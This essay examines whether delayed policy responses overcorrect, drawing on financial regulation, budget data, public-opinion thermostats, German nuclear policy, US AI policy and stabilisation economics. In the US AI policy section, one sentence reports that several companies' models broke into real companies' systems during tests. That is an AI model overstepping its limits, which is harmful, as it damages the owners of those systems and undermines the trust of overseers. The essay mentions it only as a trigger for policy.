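In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change, they conceded that AI would not remain a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do nearly everything people can. Both sides accept this but still disagree about how likely developers are to do so. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work. METR's judges did see improvement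 on these tasks, rating newer models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

The two camps overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Kapoor helped write the safety report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. Bengio and colleagues also think progress could plausibly slow before 2030.

### Observers were late too

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters (people who have predicted unusually well in the past) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent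 by September.

Cotra (2026) describes the same mistake over a shorter period in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. With ten months left, even the old seven-month doubling time would have taken the horizon past 30 hours.

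Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. A government that planned around the consensus forecast would have been late. Nobody has scored forecasts of lost human influence, because there is no agreed measure of it. Naam's comparison suggests that people can underestimate benchmark progress while overestimating its practical effects.

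Tests of AI capability also become outdated as models improve. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it published an update with longer tasks six months later. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would have grown to about 2.6 times its initial length in those six months.

Some of the evidence exists but is secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but the redactions made it much harder for outsiders to judge whether those conclusions were justified.

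### Whether AI could speed up government

The evidence so far is mostly about office work. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant for three months, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that its own staff had become more productive. In 2025 a government tool called Consult saved work at one stage of rule-making by sorting more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it picked out nearly the same themes as officials did.

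Getting a 79-month law under the 27-month limit for work hours would mean cutting the total by two-thirds. The United Arab Emirates hopes for a similar saving, as the Financial Times reported in 2025 that the country's government expected AI to make lawmaking 70 per cent faster. But the Emirates' parliament has only an advisory role, so ministers have fewer people to persuade. In the EU, much of the time went on getting governments, Parliament and standards committees to agree. An AI system can draft a compromise in minutes, but the parties still have to accept it.

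AI could probably shorten the observation lag more easily, because noticing a problem does not require anyone's agreement. In the insurance example, a year passed before anyone connected the refusals. Software that read every complaint to every regulator might have found the pattern within weeks, and similar tools could track which tasks firms have automated, as Liu wants governments to do. These tools would need firms' records, though, and governments would first have to pass a law requiring firms to share them.

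## Time series and cases: does policy overcorrect after late alarm?

If politics behaved like the shower, a late law would be too strong, the next legislature would undo too much of it, and policy would keep swinging around its target. Some long runs of laws, budgets and opinion polls do show swings. Others show a ratchet, in which every crisis adds laws that are rarely repealed, or long periods of little change broken by sudden bursts.

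If a scandal produced a strong AI law, what followed would depend on which of these patterns holds. Under oscillation, legislators would loosen the law too far and then tighten it again. Under a ratchet, the law would stay, mistakes included, and the next scandal would add a second law. If policy moves in bursts, legislators would mostly leave the subject alone for years, whether the law was too strong or too weak.

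### Financial crises: a wave or a ratchet

Financial law is a good place to look for overcorrection because crashes are easy to date. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve" in the United States. After a crash, Congress passes strict legislation. Regulators then implement it half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut the law back. Coffee draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain this. A few large banks with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of depositors who each have little at stake. A crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome this advantage for a while, but the banks keep lobbying after the anger fades.

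The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, is a mild example of overcorrection. It led to a rule requiring outside auditors to fully audit a company's internal controls, which proved expensive for small companies. The board that oversees auditors relaxed the rule within a few years, and Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 and many newly listed ones in 2012.

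The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lost more. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), Coffee follows several of its parts:

- Banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced especially strict supervision. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018.
- The Volcker rule, which stops banks from trading for their own profit, took effect only in 2015. Regulators proposed to loosen it three years later.
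- Regulators drafted limits on bonuses that reward risky deals in 2011, and again in 2016, but never adopted them.

Coffee accepts that parts of both laws were too strict at first. The $50 billion threshold, for instance, was probably too low, but $250 billion may be too high. Countrywide, a mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, had assets between those two figures, as did Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review partly blamed the looser rules for that failure, which supports Coffee's view that the retreat went too far.

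The timing is less regular than a sine curve. Britain's ban on most joint-stock companies, which followed the South Sea Bubble of 1720, lasted about a century. Serious erosion of the American banking and securities laws of the 1930s began after about fifty years, and that of Dodd-Frank after only a few. A single loop with a fixed delay would not produce such different intervals. Coffee's explanation also doesn't require a delay, since banks would resist a timely law just as hard.

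In 2018, Coffee observed that Europe had reformed its financial rules more slowly and had not rolled the reforms back. No single party can win control of the European Union, so lobbyists can't reverse a law by persuading one party's leaders. But Coffee also suggested that Europe's retreat might come later. The EU can retreat quickly, at least outside finance. It took about eight months to postpone its rules for high-risk AI through the AI omnibus.

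Writing about the same American laws, the law professor Roberta Romano argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014) that Congress legislates in a crisis, before anyone understands what went wrong, and so adopts ready-made proposals that fit the problem badly. In her account, the flaws persist because American checks and balances make any law hard to repeal, and each crisis adds another layer of law.

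Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* supports this with the length of the main statutes. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 has 31 pages and the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 has 37, while Sarbanes-Oxley has 66 and Dodd-Frank 848. The older pages hold more text, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Congress was also slow to correct its laws, taking eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery and eight to exempt the smallest companies from Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirement.

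Romano and Coffee look at some of the same revisions and disagree about whether they were slow or fast. They also measure different things. The text of financial law has grown, as Romano says, while regulators and lobbyists have weakened what it requires in practice, as Coffee says. Agencies had missed 104 of Dodd-Frank's rule-making deadlines by its first anniversary. A country can therefore have a long statute and a weak correction, which is a reason not to judge its AI policy by the number of AI laws it has passed.

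### Long stillness and sudden bursts

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have studied policy change in ordinary years as well as after crises, mostly through budgets. They and their colleagues take the yearly percentage change in each category of spending, such as schools or roads, and plot how often each size occurs. If governments adjusted every programme in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news, the plot would be a bell curve. The real plots have a much taller peak, because most programmes barely change in a given year, and fatter tails, because a few change by very large amounts.

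Their explanation is institutional friction, the effort it takes to turn a demand into a decision. Suppose the need for a programme grows by 1 per cent a year, but getting a change through the legislature is so much trouble that nobody tries until the gap reaches 10 per cent. Spending stays still for ten years and then jumps by 10 per cent. More friction should mean longer waits and larger jumps. As expected, Baumgartner (2009) found that within each country studied, change was more bursty in institutions where decisions take more effort. Britain, where a government with a majority faces few obstacles, also has less bursty budgets than the United States or Belgium, though that comparison covers only seven democracies.

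The jump in this example is late, sudden and large, but it brings spending exactly to where it should have been, so it isn't an overcorrection. Someone who saw only the jump might easily mistake it for one. Friction can still cause overcorrection if legislators are using old information when they finally act. A response that waits for a threshold is also sharp, and sharper responses made Itkin's simulated population less stable.

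Budget plots can't show whether policy overcorrects, because they record the size of changes but not their order. A big increase followed by a big cut looks the same as two unrelated changes. Researchers also disagree about how best to measure how fat the tails of the distribution are (Workman and Thomas, 2024). Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn against relying on a popular type of graph to show that budget changes follow a power law. Still, bursts of large change appear in so many datasets that they are probably real.

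### The public as a thermostat

Voters may provide a corrective loop of their own. In the thermostat model, which Christopher Wlezien proposed in 1995, people want a certain level of policy and compare it with what they get:

R = P\* − P

P\* is the level of spending the public wants, P is the actual level, and R is the public's demand for more. When the government spends more, R falls, and if P exceeds P\*, R becomes negative and people ask for cuts. If politicians respond to R, policy moves towards P\*.

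Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, compared public support for more government spending with actual spending in the United States, Britain and Canada over 14 to 26 years. Polls asked whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, health and other programmes. Net support was the percentage who answered "too little" minus the percentage who answered "too much". In the United States, a 3.3 per cent increase in defence spending lowered net support by 2.1 points. In Britain, a 4 per cent increase lowered it by 15 points. Americans also responded to spending changes in all five domestic areas tested.

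The lags in this model are short. The public responds to spending in the same fiscal year, and budgets follow opinion from the previous year, when governments make most budget decisions. Soroka and Wlezien chose these lags based on their knowledge of budgeting, so the good fit is consistent with a one-year delay but does not prove that one year is the best estimate.

A one-year delay should be quite safe. In the simple equation for a corrective loop, swings would grow only if governments corrected the gap at a rate of more than 157 per cent a year, and budgets rarely change nearly that fast. But the delay is this short only because spending is easy to change and its direction is easy to report. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Soroka and Wlezien explain that newspapers and television give people a good signal of where national policy is heading.

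The thermostat works less well where the signal is confusing. Canadians responded to overall social spending, but among individual domestic programmes they responded clearly only to welfare and the environment. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, extended the test to 17 countries, measuring support for government spending on a scale from −100 to +100. When spending rose by one per cent of GDP, support fell by about 2.3 points in countries with strong central governments. In highly federal countries it fell by 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wlezien and Soroka think people in federal countries find it harder to tell which government is doing what.

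This estimate rests on only 31 observations from 13 countries. It is also hard to reconcile with the clear response in the United States, which is federal too, although the earlier study covered particular programmes rather than spending as a whole.

Whether public opinion moves against the president's party depends on the issue as well. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) compiled 66 series of American opinion and tested some of the longest for this movement. On issues that regularly divide the parties, such as taxes and health care, 20 of 21 series moved away from the president's party, about half of them by a statistically significant amount. Ten issues without a steady party divide showed no sign of this pattern. Opinion on science and technology, if anything, moved the other way. Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people rose whichever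 party was in power.

Coggins and colleagues conclude that most people don't follow policy in detail, but infer its direction from which party holds the White House. This alone can make opinion swing. In a simple example, a third of voters want more government than either party offers, a third want less than either, and the rest are in between. Under the Democrats, only the first third ask for more. Under the Republicans, the middle third join them, so support for more government doubles from 33 to 67 per cent without anybody changing their mind. If the parties alternate in power every 8 to 12 years, support for more government rises and falls at the same interval.

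AI may be one of the issues where this loop is missing. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's harms in November 2026. Without a clear party divide, voters could not easily tell whether AI policy had become too strict or too lax.

### Four reasons for a reversal

Policy can swing back for reasons unrelated to delay, and timing is the best way to tell them apart.

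| Cause | When the reversal comes | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed correction | After people see the effects of the earlier policy; roughly two lags separate one reversal from the next | Policy goes too far in both directions |
| Party turnover | Soon after a change of government, whatever the state of the problem | The winning party promised it beforehand |
| Lobbying | Gradually, once public attention fades | Changes favour the organised side and often concern technical details |
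| New information | Soon after an event or discovery, at irregular intervals | Rival parties, or several countries, move together |

A full cycle in the shower equation takes four delays, so the "two lags" are half a cycle. In a loop with the AI Act's lag of 79 months, a full cycle would take about 26 years.

Party politics has a cycle of about this length. Merrill, Grofman and Brunell (2010), in *Do British Party Politics Exhibit Cycles?*, found a period of about 28 years in the British parties' share of seats between 1832 and 2005, and *Are There Cycles in National Politics?* reports 25 to 30 years for the United States. Merrill and colleagues explain the cycle by negative feedback between voters and parties. This is only weak evidence that the whole system has a lag of about seven years, because the British record contains only about six full cycles and measures seats, not policy.

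### German nuclear power

Germany changed direction on nuclear power several times in two decades. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens banned new reactors and limited the existing ones to about 32 years of operation each. A centre-right government under Angela Merkel extended this by an average of 12 years in late 2010. Within days of the start of the Fukushima disaster on 11 March 2011, Merkel's government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down. That summer parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, a government that included the Greens kept the last three running until 15 April 2023.

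The dates of these decisions don't fit a textbook oscillation, although the pattern looks like one. The second decision came eight years after the first, and the third only about three months after that. By then the extension had hardly begun to affect which reactors ran, so nobody could have been responding to its results.

Party turnover explains the first two decisions much better. The Greens had entered the federal government in 1998, and the centre-right parties had campaigned for longer operation before winning in 2009. The operators also wanted the extension, so lobbying may have played a part.

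The same chancellor and coalition that had approved the extension reversed it in 2011, immediately after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Switzerland and Italy also turned away from nuclear power that spring, as one would expect if governments were responding to shared news, though Britain and France did not. It is less clear what Germany learned about its own reactors. In May 2011 its Reactor Safety Commission found them better protected against flooding and power failures than Fukushima had been. The accident may have changed voters' opinions more than experts' estimates, and an important state election was two weeks away when it happened.

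Germany's swing in nuclear policy looks smaller over the longer period. The 2011 law set the last reactor closures for about when they would have happened under the 2002 law. Apart from an extension of reactor lifetimes that was law for less than eight months, Germany kept to the course it had chosen before Fukushima.

The reversals were still expensive. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that the exit cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because coal plants replaced some of the lost electricity and their pollution killed people. Supporters of the exit would answer that it removed a small risk of catastrophe and limited the amount of radioactive waste. Whether the exit was an overcorrection depends on how much weight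 one gives these benefits.

### US federal AI policy since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

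The revocation came less than fifteen months after the order and resulted from a change of governing party. The Republican platform had already promised repeal in July 2024. If delay had caused the revocation, the implied lag would be about seven months, hardly long enough for agencies to carry out the order's instructions, let alone for anyone to judge the results.

The accord can't have the same explanation, because the same administration was still in office. It followed a summer in which Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, so new information is a plausible cause. But companies may also have preferred voluntary commitments to a binding law, which would make the accord partly a success for lobbying. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

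Congress might now produce a burst of AI legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None has become law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. According to another Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, AI decided few votes, but strong legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

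If such a law passes, its later history should help to distinguish the explanations. A repeal soon after the Republicans next win full control would support the turnover explanation. If regulators missed their deadlines and Congress raised the thresholds once the headlines had faded, that would fit Coffee's pattern. Colorado's repeal shows that such a retreat can begin even before a law applies. Romano would expect the law to survive with its flaws. A swing caused by delay would come only after the law had visibly done too much, which would probably take most of a decade.

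So far, the federal government has not overcorrected. Neither the order nor the accord limited how capable a model could be, and the accord is voluntary. Federal policy has moved between weak measures and weaker ones, as climate policy often did. These swings lower the average gain, though they can look like overcorrection. They also give companies a reason to wait for the next government before spending money on compliance.

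### Overcorrection or a weak response: which costs more

Estimates of the US output lost to the 2008 financial crisis range from a few trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013). Bank rules that cost $50 billion a year would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion crisis by half a percentage point. Risking some overregulation seems sensible on numbers like these.

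Romano would object that rules written in a panic may not lower the chance of harm at all. Sarbanes-Oxley's requirements for company boards and auditors apparently did not help banks survive the crisis that began five years later, yet companies are still paying for them. Kaal adds in *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* that rules which stay fixed until legislators act again will often be wrong because the economy keeps changing. The comparison therefore depends on whether a late response is merely too strong, in which case it still reduces the danger, or misdirected, in which case it can impose all the burdens of overcorrection without reducing the danger.

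Overcorrection can also be hard to undo. Germany can't simply restart reactors that their owners have dismantled, and approving a useful medical system later doesn't help people who died because licensing delayed it. A clumsy law might also discredit the next attempt at regulation, as the expensive audits required by Sarbanes-Oxley gave companies a good argument against it.

A society that has regulated AI too strictly still has voters, courts and a legislature that can loosen the rules. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how a loss of human influence would spread, a society that responds to it too weakly might not be able to tighten its rules later. This is a good reason to accept some overcorrection where people might lose the power to correct anything else, such as in automating police forces or courts. It is a much weaker reason for strict rules on automating insurance claims,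 where a legislature that did too little the first time could pass a stronger law.

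## Economic stabilisation: seventy years of policy made with lags

Since the Second World War, governments have used taxes, public spending and interest rates to limit booms and slumps. They have had many chances to try, with twelve recessions in the United States alone between 1948 and 2020. For most of that time, economists have argued about whether a late correction is better than none.

### Phillips's three corrections

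Bill Phillips trained as an electrical engineer before becoming an economist, and he treated the economy much as engineers treat a machine. In 1949 he built a seven-foot model of it, in which coloured water flowing through pipes represented spending, saving and taxes. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* (2009) describes its demonstration at the London School of Economics.

In *Stabilisation policy in a closed economy*, Phillips (1954) complained that economists judged policies by where the economy would end up and ignored how it got there. A policy with a good end point could cause fluctuations on the way, or even make a stable economy unstable.

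In Phillips's model, firms adjust production to demand after a lag, and the government adds to demand or subtracts from it. Let x be production's departure from its target. Bueno, in *Stabilization Policy Debate, Control Theory and System Dynamics Methodology*, sets out the government's rule, which adds up three corrections:

policy = −(a·x + b·∫x dt + c·dx/dt)

The government responds to the current gap with strength a, to the sum of past gaps with strength b, and to the gap's rate of change with strength c. Industrial PID controllers combine the same three signals.

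Suppose people spend three-quarters of any extra income, and demand falls permanently by 1 per cent of output. Without a policy response, lower spending reduces incomes, which reduces spending again, until production is 4 per cent below target. A policy that adds demand equal to half the current gap would reduce the gap to 1.3 per cent. It cannot close the gap completely, because the added demand would fall to zero if the gap closed.

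Basing the correction on the sum of past gaps solves that problem, because the sum remains when the gap closes. But the sum starts to fall only after production has risen above its target, so this correction tends to overshoot.

Lags make the overshoot worse. Suppose production responds to demand with an average lag of three months and policy takes effect with an average lag of six, both gradually. Combining the equations and applying a standard stability test shows that the swings die out only if

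b < 8 × (0.375 + c) × (0.25 + a)

A government that reacted only to accumulated gaps would have to keep b below 0.75. If it also reacted to the current gap, with a at 0.5, the limit on b would rise to 2.25. Reacting to the trend as well, with c at 0.25, would raise it to 3.75. But the trend may have changed by the time policy takes effect. If the delay is half a cycle, action meant to slow a fall in production will instead speed up a rise.

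How the effect is spread over time also matters. Bueno simulated the model with two kinds of production lag, both averaging half a year. Stronger corrections worked better when production began to respond at once, but the strongest caused explosive swings when the response had to pass through three stages, so that little happened at first. Phillips concluded in 1957 that the worst arrangement is a long wait followed by an abrupt correction. Many laws take years to pass and then apply in full from a single date, so his conclusion is an argument for phasing in a late law.

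By 1961, as Laidler explains in *Phillips in Retrospect*, Phillips favoured a general sales tax that the government would change often and by small amounts. Such a tax can be changed quickly. The British government announced a temporary cut in value-added tax on 24 November 2008, and shops were charging the lower rate a week later.

### Friedman's condition

Phillips wanted better measurements so that governments could design better corrections. Friedman believed that the market economy was fairly stable by itself and that governments would probably make it less so. *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983) summarises Friedman's 1953 argument that a policy must match the disturbance it is meant to offset in both timing and size.

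The argument follows from the formula for the variance of a sum. Let X be how far income would depart from its trend without any policy, and Y the effect of the policy. If σ stands for the typical size of each (its standard deviation) and ρ for the correlation between them, then

variance of (X + Y) = σX² + σY² + 2ρσXσY

Policy helps only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which means

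ρ < −σY / (2σX)

If the policy is as large as the disturbance, the correlation between them has to be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the variance. Pushing in the right direction slightly more often than not is not enough. A policy of that size that was uncorrelated with the disturbance would double the variance.

Without stabilisation policy, an economy might swing 3 per cent above and below its trend every six years. A policy whose effects are as large as those swings but arrive six months late has a correlation of −0.87 with them, and reduces the swings to about 1.6 per cent. If the same policy takes effect 18 months late, the stimulus for each slump peaks when the economy would already be back at its trend and heading into a boom, so the swings grow to 4.2 per cent.

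| Policy takes effect after | Correlation with disturbance | Swings with full-sized policy | Swings with half-sized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | −1.00 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 6 months | −0.87 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 12 months | −0.50 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 18 months | 0 | 4.2% | 3.4% |

A full-sized policy does as much harm as good when it lags by one-sixth of the cycle, which is 12 months here. Halving its size extends this limit to about 15 months, but a policy of any size does harm if it comes more than a quarter of a cycle late.

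Friedman's remedy was for the central bank to increase the money supply at a steady rate whatever the economy did. The evidence on whether this would have worked better than actual policy is mixed. Bordo and Schwartz report that in simulations, a fixed rule would have beaten actual American policy between the world wars, but that most studies of the period from 1945 to the mid-1960s found that actual policy did better. A later study of nine industrial countries from the late 1960s to the late 1970s again found that the rule would have done better.

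A fixed rule for money growth can also cause overshoot, as Gordon (1978) argues in *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?* While inflation stays high in a slump, steady money growth leaves little room for output to recover. If inflation then falls, more of the growth in spending goes into output, and the recovery speeds up just as the economy approaches its target.

### Long lags and unpredictable ones

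Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, found that longer lags called for a stronger response. The policy they studied begins to work in the period when the government adopts it, and a longer lag only spreads out the rest of its effect. The government therefore has to push harder to get enough effect early on. This seems to contradict the control theory described earlier, but that theory's critical delay concerns a wait in which the policy has no effect at all.

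Cooper and Fischer agreed with Friedman that unpredictable lags were a reason for caution. But even with such lags, a weak enough response always reduced the swings in their model, provided that disturbances tended to persist from one period to the next. The economy in their model returned to its target without help, so they did not test whether a weak response could hold down something that grows by itself.

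Uncertainty about a policy's strength is another reason to do less. In 1967 William Brainard showed that a government facing this uncertainty should aim to close only part of the gap. If v is the uncertainty in the policy's effect divided by its expected effect, the best share to aim for is 1/(1 + v²). If a policy is expected to raise output by 10 units, give or take 5, the government should aim to close 80 per cent of the gap. If the uncertainty is as large as the expected effect, it should aim to close half.

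Gordon thinks a government can avoid most of this danger by saving its strongest measures for deep slumps. When output is far below target, even a policy that has a stronger effect than expected is unlikely to cause an overshoot straight away, and a recovery planned over two or three years leaves time to adjust.

### How long the lags are

The committee that dates American recessions announced on 1 December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Governments don't wait for the committee, but the early data they use can be badly wrong. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed the US economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent. Statisticians later revised this to more than 8 per cent.

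Decision lags depend mainly on who decides. Laidler notes that the American tax cut of the early 1960s, meant to manage demand, took 18 months or more to put in place. Its supporters had tried to avoid such delays by giving the president standby power to change taxes temporarily, but Congress never agreed. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can by contrast change interest rates without a new law, and its committee meets eight times a year.

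Changes in interest rates then take much longer to affect the economy. Havranek and Rusnak (2013), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, combined 67 studies and found that, on average, prices reached their lowest point 29 months after a rise in interest rates. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 in the formerly communist countries studied. Older estimates are shorter partly because they measure a different lag. Gordon measured the time from the tightest point of monetary policy to the start of a recession and found an average of 8.5 months, with a range of six to ten, across only four episodes.

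If a rate rise did nothing for 29 months and then took full effect at once, the simple corrective loop would become unstable at a gain above 0.65 per year. In practice the effects build up gradually and central banks set rates using forecasts of inflation, so they can respond more strongly before the loop becomes unstable. But forecasts can also delay a response. In 2021 the Federal Reserve expected high inflation to pass without higher rates. It first raised them in March 2022, about a year after inflation had gone above its 2 per cent target, and by then consumer prices had risen 8.5 per cent in a year. The committee could have raised rates at any meeting, so the delay came from misjudging inflation.

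### Corrections that need no decision

Automatic stabilisers avoid the decision lag. When people earn less, they owe less income tax, and when they lose their jobs, many can claim benefits. Employers deduct less tax from the next pay packet, while benefits usually take a few weeks to arrive. Both corrections shrink as incomes recover, so nobody has to vote for an unpopular tax rise to end them.

Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis*, simulated how much of a loss in income tax and benefit systems would absorb. If everyone's earnings fell by the same percentage, these systems would absorb 38 per cent of the loss in the European Union and 32 per cent in the United States. If unemployment caused the loss, they would absorb 47 per cent in the EU and 34 per cent in the United States. Within Europe, southern and eastern countries had much weaker stabilisers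 than northern ones.

In the six-year cycle above, promptly absorbing 38 per cent of a disturbance would reduce swings of 3 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. A full-sized policy would have to take effect within about seven months to do as well. This comparison is rough because Dolls and colleagues measured household income, and people don't spend all of it. They estimate that automatic stabilisers offset up to 30 per cent of the fall in demand in the EU and up to 20 per cent in the United States.

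Friedman preferred such automatic rules partly because people can be slow to reverse a mistake. In a passage quoted by AIER, an American economics institute, he argued that inertia and politics make a wrong discretionary decision likely to be followed by more in the same direction. Automatic reactions can also be wrong, but they are less likely to stay wrong for long.

### Stimulus in 2008 and 2020

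In discretionary policy, legislators decide on each response separately. The US Congress passed its first stimulus law of the financial crisis in February 2008, two months after the recession began. Most households had received their tax rebates by July. Unemployment kept rising, but Congress did not pass the much larger Recovery Act, worth about $787 billion, until February 2009. The Congressional Budget Office expected less than a quarter of that money to affect the budget by the end of September 2009, three months after the recession had officially ended.

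Most of the money arrived while the economy still needed it, although the timing sounds very poor by Friedman's standard. Unemployment peaked at 10 per cent in October 2009 and stayed above 8 per cent for nearly three more years. A late correction does less harm when the problem lasts a long time. Over the same period, automatic stabilisers added roughly 2 per cent of GDP a year to the federal deficit without any new law.

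Congress was much faster in 2020, passing a package of about $2 trillion within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States. The first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed it. Unemployment benefits, which should have been quicker, took longer to reach many people because state offices could not cope with the number of claims. An automatic rule still depends on staff and computers to apply it.

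Congress added about $900 billion of pandemic relief in December 2020 and another $1.9 trillion in March 2021, eleven months after the recession had ended. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà et al., 2022) estimates that US pandemic spending as a whole may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (Bernanke and Blanchard, 2023) instead attributes most of the early surge to energy prices and shortages. The 2021 package probably overcorrected, but it is hard to say by how much.

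### The Sahm rule

A government can also decide in advance to make extra payments when unemployment rises, as Claudia Sahm (2019) proposed in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*. The trigger, now known as the Sahm rule, compares the average unemployment rate over the last three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous year. If the rate had risen by at least half a percentage point, the government would send everybody a payment, at a total cost of about 0.7 per cent of GDP. It would make further payments if unemployment stayed high.

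Sahm chose half a point because, in data going back to 1970, unemployment had risen that much early in every recession and almost never at other times. In 2008 the rule would have signalled a recession by spring, more than six months before the official announcement.

But in both crises Congress acted before the trigger would have. In 2020 the trigger would have come on 8 May, when the April unemployment figures were published, but Congress had already passed its package in March. The rule would have been more useful in late 2008, when the rebates had run out and the next law was months away.

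The signal can also be wrong. In August 2024 the latest figures crossed the threshold, but no recession followed that year. Sahm had warned that unemployment was rising partly because more people were looking for work, which is much less worrying than mass layoffs. If the payments had been law, the government would have sent out about $200 billion while the Federal Reserve was still trying to reduce inflation. Sahm's rule was fairly reliable for the recessions used to design it, but it failed in a later case when unemployment rose for a different reason.

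### When people anticipate the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to data from an old policy may not predict the effects of a new one, because people learn how a government responds and change their behaviour. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to Phillips's equations because the economy's responses in them stay the same whatever rule the government follows.

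In Gordon's example from the 1970s, American workers responded to years of inflation by demanding contracts that raised their wages in line with prices, which changed how inflation spread through the economy. People also respond to how long they expect a policy to last. A temporary rise in income tax barely reduced American spending in 1968, because households saved less instead of buying less. A temporary cut in sales tax can have a stronger effect than a permanent one, because people bring purchases forward. But if they hear about the cut while legislators are still debating it, they postpone purchases and deepen the slump.

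Some economists went further and argued that a predictable policy could not affect output at all. Gordon replied that output had stayed well below normal in much of the world between 1976 and 1978, even though inflation was steady and easy to predict. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) traces part of the dispute to models in which today's departure from the target has no effect on tomorrow's. In such a model, a disturbance disappears before the government can respond, so feedback can only do harm.

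Control theory can handle people who react to the controller, as American Scientist points out, because every feedback loop involves mutual adjustment. An engineer would include people's expectations in the model and check whether the combined system settles. The article also cites work by Ray Fair and Glenn Rudebusch suggesting that people in the real economy anticipate policy less than Lucas supposed. These results may not apply to AI companies, which are few and employ lawyers to study each bill.

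The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market, which gives companies a reason to launch early, so announcing the correction could speed up the change it is meant to slow. Anticipation can also help, because companies that believe a ban is coming and will last may stop investing in the banned use years before it takes effect. An engineer who treated the growth rate as fixed would miss both effects. The same law could have a short lag if companies expected it to survive, but hardly any effect if they expected a repeal like Colorado's.

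### What economic policy has that AI policy lacks

Unemployment and inflation figures come out every month, and statisticians have collected them in much the same way for decades. Regular surveys measure how many firms use AI, but no comparable series tracks how many important decisions people still make. Without such a series, a government could not write a rule like the Sahm rule to signal when human influence is falling.

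Many central banks also have an agreed target, usually inflation of about 2 per cent, and the legal power to pursue it. Even then, policy can go wrong when the economy changes. Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, and Laidler notes that nobody recognised the slowdown at the time. Policymakers therefore overestimated how much the economy could produce without inflation. Athanasios Orphanides, then at the Federal Reserve, argued that overly strong corrections contributed to that decade's combination of inflation and high unemployment (cited in American Scientist). With AI, people disagree about what the target should be.

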